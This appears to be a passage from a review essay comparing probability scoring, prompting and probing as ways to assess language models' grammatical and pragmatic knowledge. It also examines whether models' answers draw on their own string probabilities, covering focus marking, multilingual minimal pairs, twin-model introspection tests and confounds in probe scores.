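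Ide and colleagues offer some evidence about what limits the accuracy of probability scoring. When they introduced each sentence as grammatically acceptable, as White and Arase later did, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 6.4 points. The models had no question to answer, so the improvement must come from the added words. Unlike a question about grammar, a bare sentence gives a model no indication that grammar matters more than, say, style or subject.

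The yes/no method also handles pairs of sentences with different token counts better, since its answer is a single word regardless of sentence length. In Chinese, however, probability scoring with added words gave the highest accuracy for every model.

Combining the two methods gave better results than using either one alone, so they make partly different mistakes. With Qwen2, the combination scored 1.6 points above the human score. Both methods had trouble when the bad sentence had the same words as the good one in a different order.

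### Emphasis in unfamiliar formatting

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (October 2026), Robert Pasternak proposes another obstacle to probability scoring. His test sentences differ only in which word is stressed. *Lucy only SWAM yesterday* means she did nothing else yesterday, while *Lucy only swam YESTERDAY* means she didn't swim on any other day. Linguists call the stressed part the focus. The context determines which sentence is true or appropriate.

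Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind, each with a context. In one, Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. It follows that *Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR*, but not that *Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar*, since the pub may serve food there too. Other pairs involve answers to questions, contrasts and corrections, or words such as *too* and *usually*. He marked the stressed word in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, which produced 2,256 test pairs.

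He tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. For probability scoring, he usually supplied the context as the user's message or as the start of the model's reply, and compared the probabilities of the two possible continuations. He also used forced-choice and yes/no prompts, each in two wordings.

A model might do well on such pairs just by learning which words usually carry stress. In *Mary greeted the vicar*, for example, stress falls more naturally on *vicar* than on *the*. Pasternak therefore repeated the tests without the contexts. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the pairs contain some clues of this kind, but accuracy was much higher with the contexts.

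Probability scoring was above chance for all 17 models, which suggests that even the smallest had learned something about focus. In the smaller models, it was clearly more accurate than either kind of prompt. Forced choice became more accurate with model size and significantly outperformed probability scoring in five of the 34 combinations of model and wording. Gemma 4 31B had the highest score, 95.3%, on one of the forced-choice wordings. It scored 91.7% on the other, and both were well above its probability score. This advantage held for all six kinds of sentence pair.

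Factors other than size also affected the results. Forced choice was more accurate than probability scoring in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma with one of the two wordings, but not in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with either wording. Two of the largest models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B, did worse than smaller models in their families, especially when prompted. Both have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, and Pasternak suggests that this may have hurt their performance.

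### Testing the formatting hypothesis

Pasternak's explanation is that chat models seldom mark emphasis unless the conversation calls for it. None of the contexts contained marked words, so a reply with a word in HTML bold tags, for instance, would be unusual wherever the tags appeared. The two sentences in a pair contain the same tags, so some of the tags' effect on probability should cancel out. But tags may be less likely at one point in a sentence than at another, and this difference could outweigh the effect of the context.

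A forced-choice prompt already contains the marked sentences, so it no longer matters how unlikely the model would be to write them. It also lets the model see both versions together. A yes/no prompt supplies the sentence too, but shows only one version. Because it did worse than forced choice, Pasternak suggests that seeing the pair together may help more than having the sentence supplied, although he acknowledges that better wording might have improved the yes/no results.

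If the hypothesis is right, stranger formatting should reduce accuracy more for probability scoring than for forced choice. Pasternak tested this by replacing the usual formats with ten random strings of punctuation. Each string appears before the stressed word and in reverse after it, as in `Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday`. This gave 2,820 test pairs.

Accuracy generally fell, and yes/no accuracy dropped to around chance, but probability scores remained above chance in every model. The models had therefore learned something about focus that did not depend on familiar formatting. Forced choice lost less accuracy than probability scoring in nearly every model, and was now significantly more accurate in 12 combinations of model and wording, up from five.

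Probability scoring often started with higher accuracy, so it had more to lose. Pasternak accounted for this with a statistical model that predicted accuracy with the invented markers from accuracy with the ordinary ones. At the same starting accuracy, forced choice was still more accurate than probability scoring with the invented markers.

The second experiment is fairly good evidence that unfamiliar formatting affects probability scoring more than forced choice. It is weaker evidence about why Gemma 4's lead was so large in the first experiment. In White and Arase's tests, tuning sharply lowered Gemma 4 31B's probability scores even without unusual formatting. Pasternak tested only tuned models, so we can't separate the effects of formatting from those of tuning in his results.

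### Base and tuned models in 101 languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) provides the missing comparison between base and tuned models, though for a different aspect of language. Chen and Jumelet tested base and tuned versions of 23 models from six families on MultiBLiMP, a collection of 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages, with any built-in reasoning turned off. Every pair tests agreement between a subject and a verb or participle.

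They scored sentence probabilities in three ways: with no cue, after an English sentence naming the language, and after a similar cue in the language itself. For German, the second cue was *Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch* ("This is a sentence in German"). They also asked the models in English which of two sentences was correct. For the largest model in each family, the average accuracies across languages were:

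| Method | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, no cue | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Probability, English cue | 83.6% | 80.1% |
| Probability, cue in the language tested | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Forced choice, in English | 70.1% | 69.6% |

Probability scoring did much better than prompting, but the forced choice probably understates what the models could do. Chen and Jumelet put the correct sentence first in about half the pairs but asked about each pair in only one order, so order bias could still cause errors.

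The clearest exception was again Gemma 4 31B, whose tuned version scored 82.3% with forced choice and 76.1% with probability without a cue. The comparison with the base model shows where forced choice's lead came from. The table below groups the languages by how many tokens of text Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, contains in each.

| Web text in the language | Languages | Base, probability | Base, forced choice | Tuned, probability | Tuned, forced choice |
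|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 99% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 98% | 96% | 87% | 96% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 88% | 85% | 77% | 81% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 69% | 69% | 61% | 65% |

Tuning did not improve forced choice in any of the four groups. Forced choice overtook probability scoring because the probability scores fell further. Comparing probabilities in the base model was still the most accurate of these methods overall, at 85.6%. For this model, then, the reversal is better evidence that tuning damages probability scores than that prompting reveals extra knowledge.

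For example, in one English pair, the base model gave a higher probability to *Many details remain to be worked out, but we will keep you advised*, while the tuned model gave a higher probability to the ungrammatical version with *remains*. The sentence isn't difficult, since no distracting noun stands between *details* and the verb.

Across all languages, tuning Gemma 4 31B reversed a correct ranking in 14.5% of the pairs and corrected an error in only 2.9%. The base model's margin in favour of the correct sentence tended to be smaller in the pairs that tuning reversed, with a median of 5.0 in log probability, compared with 8.0 in the pairs that stayed correct.

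Chen and Jumelet placed the sentences in each tuned model's usual chat format, so the lack of a chat format cannot fully explain the fall. The loss also varied greatly between model families. Averaged over all languages, Gemma 4 lost 9.5 points and the largest Qwen3.5 lost only 1.0. The developers have not published their tuning methods in enough detail to explain the difference.

### Model size and prompt language

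The same study supports Hu and Frank's prediction about size in the seven languages with the most web text, but not in the 36 with the least. In the first group, probability scoring's lead over forced choice in tuned Gemma 3 models shrank from 22.9 points at 1 billion parameters to 3.8 points at 27 billion. In the second, it was 3.5 points in the smallest model and 4.7 in the largest. This small gap does not show that the model handles questions well. Even the largest model's probability score was only 61.7% in those languages, so it had little knowledge that a poor prompt could fail to elicit.

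Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how well they answer questions. The tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 79.2% on probability scoring and 57.3% on forced choice, while Qwen3.5 with 9 billion scored 81.5% and 76.0%. Tuning can also make answers worse. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's forced-choice score from 70.2% to 50.7%, though it raised the probability score from 72.2% to 78.2%. In the study by Song and colleagues, prompting overtook probability scoring at 70 billion parameters, but these differences make a threshold from one set of models a poor guide to other families.

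Chen and Jumelet also argue that a cue in the language being tested brings out knowledge that plain probabilities miss. In the tuned models, the cue raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points for the 36 languages with the least web text and by almost nothing for those with the most. For 13 of those 36 languages, Chen and Jumelet had to use a substitute, such as a short phrase naming the language. The average gain for the other 23 was 2.8 points.

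Most of the benefit may come from naming the language rather than using it. For the largest tuned models, the English cue produced on average about four-fifths of the gain from the cue in the language itself. For Gemma 4 31B, the English cue worked better, at 79.8% against 78.1%. These averages cover all the languages, so the result could differ for the rarest ones.

Some of the test sets for those languages are also very small. Tupinambá, an Indigenous language of Brazil, has nine pairs, and several models got every one wrong. But it counts as much in the averages as Russian, which has 3,832.

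The forced-choice question itself was always in English. The study shows that a cue in the right language can slightly improve probability scores, but it didn't test whether a question in that language would improve a model's answers. Ide and colleagues used Chinese questions for Chinese sentences, and probability scoring with added words still did best, so translation alone is unlikely to make prompting more accurate than probability scoring in every language.

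### Inferences beyond grammar

Prompting can do better than probability scoring in much smaller models when the test is not about grammar. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested scalar implicatures, which are inferences from a speaker's choice of a weaker word over a stronger one. Someone who hears *John ate some cookies* will usually infer that he didn't eat all of them, although the sentence would still be literally true if he had. People less reliably infer *The coffee is not hot* from *The coffee is warm*. Linguists call this variation between word pairs scalar diversity.

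The study covered 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, with 100 sentences for each. Cho tested three Flan-T5 models and three Qwen2 models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. For probability scoring, she gave the model a sentence such as *The movie is good* and compared the probabilities of the continuations *The movie is not excellent* and *The movie is excellent*. She also used yes/no and forced-choice prompts, in three wordings modelled on Hu and Levy's.

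Cho concludes that neither method was consistently better, but her results mostly favour prompting. In nearly every condition, models drew the inference less often under probability scoring than under prompting. The exceptions were a few yes/no prompts with the smaller Flan-T5 models. The correlations between the two methods were weak, ranging from −0.15 to 0.27. Hu and Levy had found that probability scoring did better in several model families, including Flan-T5, so larger models alone can't explain the different result.

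A more likely reason is that the two continuations do not form a good minimal pair. One contains an extra word, *not*, which tends to lower its probability. They also have opposite meanings, and people who call a movie good may well go on to call it excellent. A model could therefore assign a higher probability to *The movie is excellent* even if it had learned that *good* often suggests *not excellent*.

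High scores from prompting are not necessarily a success either. A model that interprets sentences as people do should draw the inference often for *some* and less often for *warm*. Cho measured this by ordering the word pairs from strongest inference to weakest and fitting a slope to each model's scores. In the forced choice, the Qwen models had slopes of zero or almost zero in eight of nine conditions, often with nearly perfect accuracy. They gave the answer that counted as correct whether or not people usually draw the inference.

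The design of the forced-choice prompts may explain those flat results. The inferred meaning was always option 1, and Cho does not report reversing the order, so a model that favoured the label *1* would get almost everything right without making any inference. The yes/no prompts avoid this problem. The same Qwen models showed clear differences between word pairs on these prompts, with slopes between −0.54 and −2.25, while the slopes from their probabilities were only about −0.3.

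A fairer probability test would keep the continuation the same and change what comes before it. Researchers could measure how much more likely *The coffee is not hot* is after *The coffee is warm* than after a neutral sentence about the coffee. Both cases would then include the extra word, so its effect on the probability would largely cancel.

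## Do a model's judgments draw on its own string probabilities?

Equal accuracy can't establish that prompting and probability scoring draw on the same knowledge, because accuracy measures how many pairs a method gets right, not which ones. Two methods could each score 90% and never fail on the same pair.

Counting how often the methods agree is also misleading, because two accurate methods will usually agree just by both being right. If each is right on 90% of pairs and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that chance agreement is 90.5% when both methods are 95% accurate.

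Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 when the methods always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than their accuracies predict. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare the errors of image-recognition networks with those of people. Here are four ways in which two methods with 90% accuracy could divide 100 sentence pairs:

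| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| Slightly related | 83 | 14 | 3 | 86% | 0.22 |
| Unrelated | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| Never shared | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 |

In the second row, for example, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. The methods agree on 86 of 100 pairs, but each makes ten errors and they share only three.

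A low kappa does not always mean that the errors are unrelated. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart. If one method scores 95% and the other 75%, they must disagree on at least 20% of the pairs. Even if the worse method gets wrong every pair that the better one does, kappa reaches only 0.27.

### Answers and probabilities in 21 models

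Linguists usually assume that people judge a sentence by introspection, consulting their own knowledge of the language. Song and colleagues tested whether language models do something similar when they answer questions about grammar. They used 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The sentences came from 670 BLiMP pairs, ten from each set, and 378 *Linguistic Inquiry* pairs that differed in only one word. For each pair, the researchers measured how strongly a model favoured the good sentence in its string probabilities and in its answers to a question, which they averaged over both orders.

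The researchers worded the question in eight ways. Some versions asked which sentence was grammatical or acceptable. Others asked which sentence the model was more likely to produce, and one of these added "as a large language model". A model that could draw on its own probabilities should do especially well on this second group, since those versions ask almost directly which string is more probable.

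Every model scored above chance with both prompting and probability scoring, but kappa between the two methods was only around 0.25 across models and prompts, similar to the second row of the table. Unequal accuracy may explain some of this disagreement, since probability scoring was more accurate in models below 70 billion parameters and prompting was more accurate in the larger ones.

Song and colleagues also correlated the strengths of the two preferences. They used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, because it is hard to tell where an answer comes from when every model gets the pair right. On these pairs, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even when the answers and the probabilities came from the same model.

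Leaving out the easy pairs lowers the correlation. Between different OLMo models, it averaged 0.36 on all 1,048 pairs and 0.14 on the 294 remaining pairs. As Hu and colleagues argue, the probabilities also reflect any difference in how likely the two messages are, which a judgment of grammar should ignore. A model could therefore use the same grammatical knowledge for both tasks and still show a modest correlation.

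### Predicting the last word

Judging grammar might require unusually sophisticated introspection, so Song and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler task. They gave the models the start of a sentence and two possible last words of similar frequency. In one item, Van Gogh declares his love to a woman and proposes either *marriage* or *fielder*. They again compared the two words' probabilities with the models' answers about which word was better or which they were more likely to produce.

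The four sets had 1,000 items each. One set came from Wikipedia and another from news articles published in late October 2024, apparently after the models' training data ended. The researchers made the third set by replacing each word in the news sentences with another of the same part of speech, which produced nonsense. The fourth consisted of words in random order.

Strings of unrelated words are useful here because they have no correct continuation. On ordinary sentences, a model's answers and its probabilities may agree simply because both favour a word, such as *marriage*, that any competent model would favour. Two models are less likely to agree on whether *stark* or *crusader* should follow a string of unrelated words, so a model that can use its own probabilities to answer is easier to detect.

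### Comparing a model with its near-twins

The test for introspection has four steps:

1. Measure how strongly model A's answers favour one option in each item.
2. Measure how strongly model B's probabilities favour the same option.
3. Correlate the two sets of preferences, for every combination of A and B, including those in which A and B are the same model.
4. Check whether A's answers match A's own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

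Similarity between models matters because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Suppose model A's answers correlate at 0.24 with its own probabilities and at 0.18 with those of an unrelated model. This could happen without any introspection, because A's answers and probabilities both depend on its training text, and a quirk of that text can affect both. A model trained on the same text would share the quirk, and its probabilities might match A's answers just as well.

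The OLMo-2 models came closest to being such twins. At both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, Song and colleagues had three versions trained on the same data in different random orders, plus a final model with averaged parameters. The three versions differ only through chance events in training. If a model's answers still fit its own probabilities better than its twin's probabilities, shared training data could not explain the advantage.

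A model's answers did not fit its own probabilities noticeably better in any of the tests:

| Material | Correlation with other OLMo models' probabilities | Difference when the probabilities are the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
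| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, even though the comparison included OLMo models of the other size, which should have made differences easier to detect.

Across all 21 models, the correlation between a model's judgments and string probabilities on the disputed grammar pairs was 0.03 lower when the probabilities came from an unrelated model than when they were the model's own. The difference was significant, so researchers who hadn't tested closely related models might have taken it as evidence of introspection. It was not significant when the probabilities came from a model in the same family, the base or tuned version of the same model, or an OLMo twin.

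The researchers then controlled directly for similarity between models, measured as the correlation between two models' probabilities. With this control, a model's judgments again matched its own probabilities no better than another model's, even among models with at least 70 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that models do have knowledge of grammar that they can report when asked, but that it is distinct from the knowledge behind their string probabilities.

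### How much the null result rules out

The near-twins solve one problem but create another, because they leave little room for a difference to appear. Suppose that A's answers do depend on its own probabilities, but with a great deal of unrelated noise. The expected correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities is then

r × ρ,

where r is the correlation between A's answers and A's own probabilities, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. If r is 0.25 and ρ is 0.96, the result is 0.24. A's answers really do come from its own probabilities in this example, but the advantage over a twin is only 0.01.

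The OLMo twins were so alike that the correlation between their probabilities was not significantly lower than a model's correlation with itself. Controlling for similarity doesn't help. According to the formula, an unrelated model with a ρ of 0.6 would score 0.15 and the model itself 0.25. Similarity accounts for that whole difference, so the analysis would find no additional effect of being the same model.

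The low correlations are therefore stronger evidence than the missing advantage over twins. If a model read its judgments accurately off its string probabilities, the two should match closely, and they do not. The judgments could still depend loosely on those probabilities. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is null and that another setting, such as larger commercial models, might produce a positive one.

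*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the result as covering "some (smaller) models". That is fair for the comparison with twins, because the OLMo models had at most 13 billion parameters, but too narrow for the whole study, which included the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The OLMo models were also all base models, which often answer questions poorly.

### Models trained to predict themselves

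Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reached a more positive conclusion in *Looking Inward* with a different kind of question. They might give a model the words *Near the summits of Mount* and ask it to name the second character of its continuation without first writing the continuation out. If the model would continue with *Fuji*, the correct answer is *u*.

Models did poorly on these questions at first. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always given the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained other models on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

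One of their tests directly concerns token probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says *cat* 60% of the time, *bear* 30% and *bat* 10%. When asked for the second character of its answer, it should say *a* 70% of the time. Training on its own behaviour reduced Llama's average deviation from these ideal probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas training another model on the same behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so they did not directly teach the model how likely the alternatives were.

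Song and colleagues give two reasons why their result might differ from that of Binder and colleagues, who trained the models to predict themselves and did not control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o come from different developers, so a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

The tasks also differ. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model internally simulates its next word and then works out the property it was asked about. Comparing the probabilities of two whole sentences would take many such predictions. Their models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about a longer output, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Internal simulation may therefore work for a single word but not for judging grammar.

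Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They trained GPT-4o on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any questions about its new behaviour. Its later predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A similar experiment could get around the problem with the OLMo twins. Researchers could train one twin on text that changes the probabilities it gives to certain constructions, then check whether its answers about those constructions change too.

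Jan Betley and colleagues reported another positive result in 2025. They trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe that behaviour, as in "The code I write is insecure". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that models trained to make risky choices also described themselves as risk-seeking.

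Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on associations in their original training data. Text about insecure code often appears near examples of it, so training a model to write such code could also make it more likely to use the word *insecure*. This explanation is less persuasive for the risky choices if the training examples never name the trait. Even then, a model could report a general tendency without access to the probability of any particular string.

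### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have also produced mixed results, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. Most of them concern behaviour other than grammar.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found signs of self-knowledge in models without special training. In one of their four tasks, a model had to predict a particular word, among the first ten, of the reply it would give to a prompt. On average across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour were more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But those other models came from different families, and Naphade and colleagues did not compare nearly identical models either, so both results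 could arise simply because a model is more similar to itself than to the other models tested.

A comparison between unrelated models can still find no advantage for self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. One version of each model was trained to predict its own behaviour, and another to predict the other model's. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves.

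Two studies bear more closely on whether models can report their own probabilities. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four commercial models about their temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at reporting their own temperature than at guessing another model's from its text. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) asked a model to state the probabilities of its choices in a simulated market. The stated probabilities differed from those implied by its actual choices.

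Even if a model had a clear advantage in predicting itself, that would not show how it makes the predictions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes such advantages to a model's access to its own learned concepts, but calls this self-modeling rather than introspection because the model need not examine its current internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that a task can't demonstrate introspection if a model can solve it from the input alone.

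Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a Llama model learned, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels that researchers had derived from its activations. The labels came from a probe for whether a described action was wrong, as in *I told my baby I hated her when she cried*. Singh and colleagues shuffled which actions were labelled right or wrong before fitting the probe, so the new labels still reflected the model's activations but had no obvious connection to the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label, so in the original experiment it had probably been judging the actions rather than reporting on its activations.

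A model can also judge whether *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* is grammatical from the words in the sentence, without using the probability it would give that string. A correct answer is therefore not evidence that the model introspected. It isn't necessarily a guess either, since the model can base its answer on what it has learned about grammar.

### Reading a sentence and producing it

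If judgments and probabilities have separate sources, the judgments might rest on facts about grammar that a model has learned much as it would learn a recipe. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak proposes instead that a model may use different knowledge to interpret its input than to generate output. In a prompt, the sentence is part of the input, so the answer tests something like comprehension, while string probability tests something closer to production. On this view, a judgment could draw on knowledge that matters to the model's ordinary use of language even if it has little to do with the model's probabilities.

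The division can't be quite that strict, because a sentence being scored is also input to the model, and every word except the last affects the predictions that follow. The same layers process the words whether or not the prompt contains a question, although a question placed before the sentence can change those layers' activations. Pasternak's accuracy figures don't show how much of this processing the two tasks share.

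## Do probes find knowledge that outputs miss?

Because a probe takes its input from a model's activations, it may detect grammatical information that neither the model's answers nor its string probabilities reflect. He and colleagues argue that probes do detect such information, and that probing therefore measures competence more accurately than probability scoring does. Their probes scored highest, but the probes were also trained on labelled examples, which the other two methods did not have.

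### Three methods on the same pairs

He et al. tested the base and chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B. They used sentence pairs from BLiMP to test form and pairs from COMPS, such as *Helmet can absorb shocks* and *Cap can absorb shocks*, to test meaning.

| Method | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability scoring | compare the probabilities of the two sentences | the same |
| Prompting | ask which of two numbered sentences is better English, and compare the probabilities of *1* and *2* | ask what can absorb shocks, and compare the probabilities of *helmet* and *cap* |
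| Probing | fit a logistic regression to the last token's activations, using the labels good and bad | the same |

On form, probing scored highest (97% on syntax) and prompting lowest (56.1%). He and colleagues show the probability scores only in a chart, where they generally fall between the two. For comparison, probability scoring ranked 75% to 79% of BLiMP pairs correctly in the base models Wang and colleagues tested. On meaning, probing and probability scoring did about equally well, both well ahead of prompting.

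For this comparison, He and colleagues probed the last layer's activations, because both kinds of output also depend on that layer. The probes' lead on form therefore can't come from choosing the most favourable layer. Their success there also means that the information was still present when the model computed its next-token probabilities.

That is hard to reconcile with their argument that the last layer is a poor place to assess competence because it is specialised for predicting the next word. As evidence, they cite two-dimensional plots in which different kinds of sentences form clear groups in the middle layers but not in the last. But a probe of the last layer often scored close to 100% on form, so the plots must have lost a distinction that the activations still contained.

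The results from instruction tuning support their view better. The chat models answered questions about form more accurately than the base models, while the probe scores barely changed at any layer. We would expect this if the base models already represented the grammar and tuning mainly improved how they answered. However, the probe scores for form had little room to rise. The probe scores for meaning had more room, but tuning didn't change them or the answers much, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

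Prompting may also have done badly for reasons specific to this study. He and colleagues used one prompt per pair, so a preference for the label *1* or *2* could pull accuracy towards 50%. Hu and Frank also found that the demands of a prompt can hide much of what models of the size He and colleagues used can do. Ide and colleagues later got 89.0% on BLiMP by prompting a larger Qwen model. The gap between 97% and 56.1% is therefore specific to these models and this prompt, and is weak evidence of how far prompting falls short in general.

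He and colleagues also probed the models in Chinese and German. To test meaning, they machine-translated COMPS and had native speakers correct the translations. The corrections changed 57 of the 521 concept words in Chinese and 49 in German. In every model and language, the probes scored higher on form than on meaning. In English, the scores for meaning also levelled off at later layers.

The researchers conclude that models learn form before meaning. But layers are steps in processing a sentence, not stages of training, so their order does not show what a model learned first. The difference in accuracy also depends on the test sets. An agreement error may be easier to detect than the error in saying that caps absorb shocks. The German results were poor for all the models, possibly because some of the test sentences are very long.

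### The advantage of labelled examples

He and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the sentences into five parts, fitted the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The probe therefore always learned from many labelled examples of the same kinds of error. A prompt without worked examples gives the model no labelled examples, and probability scoring involves no fitting.

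How much a probe can gain from its labels depends on the rule and on the sentences. Take verb agreement, and suppose that the activations contain one number for the subject (+1 if plural, −1 if singular) and another for the verb, but nothing about whether the two match. A linear probe computes

score = a × subject + b × verb + c.

The scores of the two correct combinations, plural with plural and singular with singular, add up to (a + b + c) + (−a − b + c) = 2c. The scores of the two incorrect combinations also add up to 2c, so no choice of weights can put both correct combinations above both incorrect ones. If a linear probe succeeds on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations, the model itself must have combined the information about the subject and the verb.

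But if 90% of the subjects in a set are plural, the probe can reach 90% accuracy by checking only whether the verb is plural. It would get the verb's number from the model's representations and learn from the labels that plural verbs are usually correct.

Wang and colleagues removed much of this advantage by fitting their probes on intact and damaged sentences instead of BLiMP's own pairs. These probes judged 80% to 88% of BLiMP pairs correctly, which still beats probability scoring, but by much less than the scores of nearly 100% would suggest. The two studies differ in models, layers and scoring, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fitting on the benchmark accounts for a good part of the highest probe scores.

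However, a probe's success need not come mostly from the labels it is trained on. Wang and colleagues also fitted probes that could use only 0.01% of the numbers in a model's activations, or about ten, and these still did well on BLiMP. A probe this small can memorise very little, although the researchers used labels to choose those numbers.

A fairer comparison would give all three methods the same labelled sentences. Researchers could put some in the prompt as worked examples and use the others to fit a classifier on the probabilities of individual words. If a probe of the activations still did better, its lead would be harder to attribute to the labels.

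### Shared words and templates

Cross-validation keeps the test sentences out of the fitting data, but not other sentences from the same BLiMP template. If the researchers split a set at random, the fitting data may include the grammatical version of an ungrammatical test sentence.

He and colleagues checked what the probe could do without the model by replacing each sentence's activation with a random vector. A probe can memorise the labels of random vectors, but this doesn't help it label new ones, because the vectors for different sentences have nothing in common. The check therefore shows how a probe scores when it can only memorise and guess. It can't show whether the probe relies on shared words, because sentences that share a word such as *are* have partly similar activations, while their random vectors are unrelated.

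A more useful baseline is a set of fixed word vectors, which represent the words but not how they combine. *Decoding Probing*, by He, Chen and colleagues, introduced this way of probing minimal pairs and used GloVe as a baseline. GloVe is an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The paper found that the middle layers of language models capture abstract structures that GloVe does not. This is evidence that shared words don't fully explain the probe results.

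But one result in the later study suggests that they explain something. BLiMP's pairs about ellipsis include *Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few* and \**Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important*. In Llama 2, the probe could already tell such sentences apart at the input layer, where the model has not yet combined any of the words and the last token's vector depends only on that token.

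The example sentences in the paper have no full stop, so the last token probably belonged to the last word. A probe could then succeed by learning that sentences ending in an adjective like *important* are unacceptable, a pattern that someone who knew no English could learn from labelled sentences. BLiMP classes ellipsis as syntax, so this shortcut may have contributed to the 97%.

The results for meaning fit this explanation. A cap doesn't absorb shocks, but it has other properties, so *cap* can appear in both good and bad sentences. Individual words are therefore less useful for predicting the label, and on these pairs the probes had no clear lead over probability scoring. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two collections also test different kinds of knowledge.

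### Scores on different scales

The probe scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the sentences labelled acceptable by the probe that really are acceptable. Recall is the share of acceptable sentences that the probe finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose there are 100 good and 100 bad sentences, and the probe accepts 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90%. Its F1 is about 82%, while it classifies 80% of the sentences correctly.

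F1 also varies with how often a probe labels sentences acceptable, even when it is only guessing. With equal numbers of good and bad sentences, a guessing probe scores about 0.4 if it accepts a third of them, 0.5 if it accepts half and 0.6 if it accepts three quarters. To correct for this, He and colleagues adjust the probe's score on real activations, S, using its score on random vectors, R. One version of their paper uses the formula (S − R) / (1 − R), and another uses S × (2 − 2R).

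| S | R | (S − R) / (1 − R) | S × (2 − 2R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.925 | 0.776 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.833 | 1.08 |

The multiplication can give scores above the maximum of 1. For example, a score of 0.90 with a baseline of 0.4 becomes 1.08. The two formulas also rank the probes in the last two rows in opposite orders.

The version with subtraction never exceeds 1, but it moves the score for guessing to 0, while guessing earns 50% in probability scoring and forced choice. On the subtracted scale, the prompts' 56.1% would be (0.561 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.12, so correcting only the probe understates its lead. None of this could plausibly close the gap between 97% and 56.1%, but it matters more where the methods are close, as probing and probability scoring are on meaning.

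A further difference is that F1 measures verdicts on single sentences, while the other methods use a choice between the two sentences in a pair, which is usually easier. Hu and colleagues showed that string probabilities separate good sentences from bad ones poorly once the pairs are broken up. This difference probably favours the outputs.

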